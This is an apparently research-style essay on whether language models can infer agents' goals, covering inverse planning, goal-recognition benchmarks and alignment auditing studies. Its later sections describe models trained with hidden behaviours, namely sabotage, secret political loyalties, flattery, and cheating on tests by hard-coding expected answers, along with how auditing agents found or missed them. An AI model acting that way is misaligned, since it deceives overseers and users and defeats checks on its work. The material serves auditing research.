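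Even the strongest submissions contained no surprising adaptation from another field. Opus 5.5 outperformed experts mainly by using familiar techniques better. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so they did not test whether a model can recognise that something needs explaining. The company Prime Intellect similarly reports that, in its own test of research agents, the successful ingredients all resembled existing ones and no run led to a fundamentally new method.

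### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, models have produced new results. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes several from 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra then solved ten major open problems.

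Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The results are evidence against the general claim that language models can only repeat ideas from their training text. If models invented nothing in the AI research experiments, the cause is therefore more likely to be those tasks, or the particular models, than a permanent limit.

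But mathematics has an advantage over most other subjects because a proof can be checked. A model can try many approaches and discard those that fail, and one success is enough. Epoch AI's collection of open problems includes only those for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. Checking can also be cheap compared with the value of the answer. OpenAI estimated that finding its ten solutions cost roughly 2,000 dollars, according to a statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model then wrote the solutions in a form that a computer could verify.

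Nothing like a proof checker can verify a hypothesis about an agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they ruled out "get the coin" as a full account of the agent's goal, but they could not prove any other description complete. Models' success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that they can find something new, but weaker evidence that people can recognise a correct new explanation when a model offers one.

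### Ideas carried from one field to another

A model can produce a new result without using an analogy. It might find a proof by trying many standard techniques, or by combining steps that mathematicians had used separately. Even if an analogy did suggest the proof, the finished version may contain no trace of it. To show that an analogy mattered, researchers would need a record of how the model reached the result, and preferably a test of whether it could reach it without the analogy.

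Mathematicians hope to make progress by transferring methods. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of problems posed by Erdős, wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős did not know could solve many of the more obscure ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). That would often mean carrying a method from one branch of mathematics to another, which is a shorter step than from chess to genetics. Some problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" only because someone rediscovered an old solution, and a forgotten hypothesis would likewise be as useful to an investigator as a new one.

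The four biomedical trials are the clearest documented cases of transfer between distant fields. In each, the model wrote down the correspondences between the fields before it proposed a method, so the analogy is recorded as well as the result. But the model was following an instruction to look in another field, and without that instruction the models mostly stayed close to the original problem. Farmer's case of gravitational waves and weak lensing is the other good example, and there too a person had suggested how to search.

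All five cases produced a method or an equation. No published case appears to show a model using a distant analogy to propose an explanation of a particular system's behaviour that was correct and that its investigators had not considered.

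## How well models identify the goals of other agents

Whether or not analogies help, an investigator studying a puzzling AI system has to work out its goal from its behaviour. Several studies have tested language models on versions of this task, with a person, a simulated character or another language model as the agent. In some studies the model chooses from a list of goals, while in others it has to write the list itself. The difference matters because the usual way of weighing goals compares only those on the list.

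### Weighing goals against behaviour

Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what an agent did and works back to the goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal $g$ given some behaviour $b$ is

$$P(g \mid b) \propto P(g)\,P(b \mid g)$$

The first factor, the prior, is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. The second is how probable the behaviour would be if the agent had that goal. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to 1.

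Consider the CoinRun agent, which ran right after researchers moved the coin. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer thinks at first that the agent is probably after the coin:

| Goal | Prior | Probability of running right | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Go right | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

A single run is enough to reverse the observer's opinion of the agent's goal. But "reach the end wall" was not on the observer's list of goals, so its prior probability was zero and stays at zero whatever the agent does. If the agent is really heading for the wall, more evidence of the same kind only makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal. After a second, independent run to the right, the observer gives "go right" a probability of 0.99.

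Now suppose the observer had thought of the wall:

| Goal | Prior | Probability of running right | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.13 |
| Go right | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.56 |
| Reach the end wall | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.31 |

More runs of this kind would rule out the coin but could never distinguish between the other two goals, which predict the same behaviour. The observer needs a different test, such as a wall that the agent can pass through. If the agent would continue through the wall with a probability of 0.9 under "go right" and 0.05 under either of the other goals, seeing it do so would raise the probability of "go right" to about 0.96 and lower that of the wall to 0.03. This is nearly the same conclusion as before, but the observer has now tested the main alternative.

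In practice, the hard part is estimating how probable the behaviour is under each goal. Researchers usually assume that agents tend to take efficient routes to their goals but sometimes make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use a common formula for this:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(a')}}$$

$Q_g(a)$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent prefers short routes. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent choosing between a five-step and a seven-step route takes the shorter one about 88% of the time. The formula assumes that the agent has a goal. Applying it to a turtle hatchling with only a reflex would still pick out whichever goal on the list fitted best.

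### Choosing from a list

In the easiest version of the task, the model chooses from a list of possible goals that includes the true one. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck, that had about 14 possible goals on average. The models saw some or all of an agent's actions, scored every goal, and returned the goal or goals with the highest score. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

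| Share correct | 10% of actions seen | All actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Classical program | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

The classical program works out which actions an agent must take to reach each goal, and favours the goal for which the largest share of those actions has been observed. GPT-OSS, a small open model, nearly matched the program when all the actions were visible. It did better than the program when few were visible, but this is less impressive because it returned almost five goals at a time, compared with 1.3 for the program, which made it more likely to include the right one.

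GPT-4o did no better with all the evidence than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals were likely, which amounts to ignoring the agent's behaviour. The model's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list, much as GPT-4 had favoured the first of two stories.

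GPT-OSS wrote about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,000. Longer reasoning may explain much of the difference in scores, and GPT-5.4 would probably score higher if it reasoned for longer. Models still sometimes missed the right goal even when it was on the list.

### Proposing the candidates

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied what happens without a list. In their game, Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and an observer tries to guess the word before it is finished. Depending on the round, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The researchers compared the guesses of 100 people with those of a program that repeats three steps after each move:

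1. It proposes a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far.
2. It works out how well the moves up to that point fit someone who was spelling each word.
3. It keeps the words that fit best and drops the others.

If the player puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", the program may propose "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", the program drops "pink", because someone spelling that word would not cover a letter they needed.

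The program's guesses were closer to people's than those made by proposing words without checking them or by weighing every possible word from the start. People were evidently doing some proposing and some weighing. Checking made up for some, but not all, of the weakness of a poor proposer. When the program completed any stack on the table, it gave the true word an average probability of about 0.07 without checking and between 0.12 and 0.16 with checking. When it concentrated on the most recent stack, the average was about 0.14 without checking and between 0.16 and 0.18 with checking.

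The program cannot identify the true word until it proposes it, but it gets another chance after every move, when it proposes new words and checks them against the earlier moves as well. An investigator could do the same by asking for new goal hypotheses after each experiment and testing them against the old results. But Block Words is much easier than studying a trained system, because all the possible goals are in a dictionary. The program also proposed words using a simple model of which letters follow which, not a large language model.

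### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose goals that are not on a predefined list. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) combines this ability with the calculation above. A model writes the hypotheses and estimates how likely each action would be under each one, and the rest of the calculation is ordinary arithmetic.

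In the first test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant, gets close enough to a Japanese restaurant to see that it is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, including this one. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge them directly, it gave the right one an average probability of 1.2%. Reasoning step by step raised this to 11.9%, and the combined method raised it to 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the combined method gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%.

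Every method used the same 20 hypotheses, so the improvement came from weighing them better. The right hypothesis was also easy to propose, because GPT-4o was prompted to consider the person's first, second and third choice of food, and three foods can be ranked in only six ways.

Gelpí and colleagues also used the goal questions from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for things in an apartment. The combined method with GPT-4 answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. GPT-4 alone had its lowest score, 2.7%, on questions in which the person's beliefs had changed during the search. The combined method scored 80.4% on these questions, compared with 65.0% for people.

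In a more open test, a woman called Carol has to guess her colleague Alice's favourite food based on four meals Alice ate. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, among other things, but she chooses freely only once. On the other occasions she is ill, for example, or in a small town with few places to eat. The combined method gave Thai and Indian food a total probability of 37.1%, compared with 4.7% when GPT-4o judged directly. GPT-4o had mostly concluded that Alice liked cheap or plain food, which circumstances had led her to eat.

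The last of the 20 hypotheses in this test was that Alice's favourite was "something completely unexpected and unknown to you". It ended with a probability of 5.7%. A catch-all like this is one way to allow for an unconceived alternative, but it is difficult to use, because nobody can work out how an agent with an unspecified goal would behave. In the CoinRun example, suppose the observer replaces the wall with "some other goal", keeps its prior of 0.10, and guesses that such a goal would make the agent run right half the time. Its probability then rises to

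$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.5}{0.036 + 0.162 + 0.050} \approx 0.20$$

The rise is a reason to look for more hypotheses, but it isn't evidence for the wall. It also depends almost entirely on the guess of one half.

### When confidence is misleading

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model choose which mental states to consider, such as a goal or a belief. The model proposes a few possibilities for each, discards the unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities needed for the calculation. If the result is too uncertain, the system considers more mental states or looks further back in time. With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.93% on five benchmarks about people's mental states, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o alone.

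In one question, a florist sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM had to judge whether she believes the roses are fresh. It first used only the state of the roses and what she might have seen, and gave each answer a probability of 0.5. It then added her goal and her decision to use the roses, which are good evidence that she thought they were fresh. The question supplied both possible answers, so AutoToM did not have to generate the right one.

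AutoToM measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them:

$$H = -\sum_g p(g) \ln p(g)$$

It stops when the entropy, plus a small penalty for complexity, falls to 0.693 or less. This is a sensible way to decide whether to gather more evidence about known possibilities, but it can't detect a missing one. With the invented CoinRun numbers, the list without the wall has an entropy of about 0.47, and the list with the wall has an entropy of about 0.95. An investigator following this rule would accept the incomplete list and keep working on the better one. A model's confidence in the goal it ranks as most likely is therefore not evidence that its list is complete.

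Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, overlooks mental states that matter, or misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. Misjudging probabilities could be a serious problem when inferring the goal of a system like the CoinRun agent, since "go right" and "reach the end wall" differ only in what the agent does at the wall.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) also supports leaving the calculation to a separate program. A language model described an agent's situation and possible goals in code, and a separate program then ran inverse planning on that code. The results matched people's judgements better than when the language model drew the conclusions from the same code itself.

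### The cost of not having a list

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between proposing goals and choosing them. It simulates a robot that helps someone cook. The person states a vague preference, such as something sweet and healthy, and starts work, and the robot has to guess the dish and help. In one version, the robot's language model proposes possible dishes and revises them after each action. In the other, it chooses from a list of the 30 recipes that the person might be making.

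| Over 967 simulated meals | Robot proposes dishes | Robot has the list |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps per meal | 4.90 | 1.92 |
| True dish ranked first | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| True dish in top three | 98.1% | 88.9% |

The robot took more than twice as many unnecessary steps without the list, although its guesses about the dish were nearly as good and its top three guesses were better. The guesses may have been close enough to count as correct but not precise enough to guide the next step. If the same is true of AI systems, a roughly correct hypothesis about an agent's goal could still lead to poor predictions.

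The robot also did better when it could ask questions, such as whether the person wanted red or white sauce. It chose the question it expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and asked only when the answer seemed worth the interruption. Without the list, but with questions and a larger language model, it took 3.12 unnecessary steps. Experiments can likewise reduce uncertainty about an AI system's goal, as the wall that the agent could pass through did in CoinRun.

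A language model should be good at proposing dishes, because the web is full of recipes, and Ghose and colleagues also used ordinary dishes, including pasta, salads and smoothies. The web also has plenty of text about restaurants and lost objects. These studies therefore mostly show that models can propose common human goals, and provide little evidence about goals that would seem strange to a person, such as moving to the right.

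### Audits of language models

Some researchers have used language models as the agents whose goals must be identified. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and other people try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how developers reward models. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

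People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, which are language models set to find out what behaviors or goals another model has been trained to have. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent able to chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

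That is a large improvement, but less than one might expect from many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance, and the combining step never lost a correct answer, only four attempts would give a success rate of

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$$

Either the agents tended to miss the goal for the same reasons, or some correct findings got lost when the researchers combined them. The published figures do not show which. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate could be lower on a new game.

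Results from a single game are also weak evidence about hidden goals in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as always flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one group of models favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

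The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It examined each target, wrote up to about 25,000 tokens, and then had to make ten predictions. An attempt succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. These are some of the average success rates, based on 16 attempts per target with each tool:

| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
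| Chat, and raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, and replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another language model wrote a varied set of inputs for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own inputs, it did no better with the same tools than with chat. It often failed to use the tools, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. So the benefit came from combining a useful tool with varied inputs.

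Tools for examining a target's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, perhaps because these models could reproduce similar descriptions. A system that acquired its goal by accident might never have read a description of it, so the 58% figure may be too high for such systems.

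With ten predictions per attempt, the success rate measures how often the list includes the right hypothesis. This suits an investigator who wants hypotheses worth testing, but not one who needs a complete list or a single answer to believe. Even with the best tool, the list omitted the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts, and an investigator studying a real system would have no answer key to check for such omissions. Mode collapse could contribute to them if several of the ten predictions are versions of the same idea.

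### From a clue to a hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors often had the evidence they needed but did not see what it meant. They think checking an idea is easier than "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities".

One group of target models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected answers to the tests. A tool that reads internal activity showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditors then asked general questions about coding and puzzles instead of checking how the model dealt with tests. Another group of models became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Transcript summaries described this, but auditors mistook the unusual pattern for a more familiar one, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

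Auditors did much better when a clue pointed almost directly to the answer. With chat alone, they rarely discovered the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Another tool made these models write messages as if they were users, and the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditors then tested how the models treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another.

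Suggestions could also narrow the search. Auditors with transcripts from the earlier audit examined the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their tests to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, which auditors with chat alone hardly ever raised. They found models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17, but their successes with models that have a strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

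Gick and Holyoak's students similarly proposed fewer other solutions when they had a useful story. The transcripts were not analogies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives investigators a reason to collect some hypotheses from an auditing agent before showing it anyone else's.

### Goals that models invent

An auditor can also report a goal that doesn't exist. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* by including two benign models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the benign ones. The result is encouraging, but it covers only five models, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

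Asking a model about its own goals is riskier, because it may invent them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) told a version of Llama with no planted behaviour that it was a fictional assistant, then pressed it to name its hidden goal. It often invented one, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its imaginary developer. These partly matched two of the behaviours in AuditBench, forming an emotional bond with users and self-promotion. A judge counted 9% of the answers as matching one of these behaviours and 6.5% the other. After training on the answers of another model with no planted behaviour, the highest figure for each was 16.5%.

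The percentages cover only inventions that happened to match a planted behaviour, so the model may have invented goals more often than that. Even a rate of 9% makes an admission hard to interpret. Suppose that 5% of models really want to keep users engaged and say so half the time when pressed, while the others claim it 9% of the time. The probability that a model which makes the claim really has the goal is

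$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

The first two figures are invented, but the calculation shows why an investigator should treat such an answer as a hypothesis and look for behaviour that supports it. Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar problem with a tool that altered a target's internal activity to make it more honest. The targets often reported faults they did not have, and auditors wasted time investigating them. The tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

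The invented goals resemble familiar complaints about technology companies, which suggests that the model was drawing on common ideas about AI systems' hidden goals. An auditing agent could draw on the same ideas when it makes predictions about another model. If it does, it will sometimes predict planted behaviours correctly without relying on evidence from the target, because the people who designed those behaviours know these ideas too. To check for this, researchers could ask the agent for ten predictions before it examines the target and count how many planted behaviours they cover.

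### Planted goals and unconceived ones

Even a perfect score on AuditBench would not show that a model can find an unconceived alternative, because somebody had to think of each of the 14 behaviours in order to plant it. An auditing agent's hypothesis is new only in the sense that the agent was not told about the behaviour. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalties, also reflect worries that safety researchers had already written about.

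The scoring is also a problem because it counts only the planted behaviour as correct. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may have kept odd habits from the original Llama model, but an auditor that discovered one of these would get no credit. This kind of benchmark can therefore count the most original hypothesis on a list as a mistake.

Most of the planted behaviours, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, describe what a model does without identifying a goal. A few, such as wanting the user to become attached, are closer to goals. An auditor that correctly describes a behaviour may still have to work out what goal, if any, explains it, as researchers did after seeing the CoinRun agent run past the coin.

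Of these studies, Anthropic's work comes closest to an unplanned discovery. One of its agents held hundreds of conversations with each model it examined, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. When Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4, it also uncovered behaviours that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. This is good evidence that automated audits can reveal unexpected behaviour. But the agent produced many transcripts for people to review, and did not propose a goal that would explain the behaviour.

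A better test of novelty would use systems whose goals nobody chose. Researchers could train game-playing agents in levels where several features always accompany the reward, as the wall and the right-hand side did in CoinRun. People and language models would separately list the goals each agent might have learned before any further experiments were run. Researchers would then test which goals fit each agent's behavior and check whether the models had listed any of these that the people had missed.

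None of these studies isolates the role of analogy. The auditing agents may have compared their targets with other systems, but the researchers did not vary or measure this. The programs for cooking and restaurants could have succeeded just by knowing what people commonly want. To test whether analogy helps, researchers could instruct one group of auditing agents to write out the relations in a target's behaviour and look for a similar case elsewhere. A second group would get the same number of requests for hypotheses, with no mention of analogy. AuditBench would suit a first trial because researchers can run it repeatedly and change one tool at a time, although its planted behaviours would limit what the trial could show about goals no one has conceived of.
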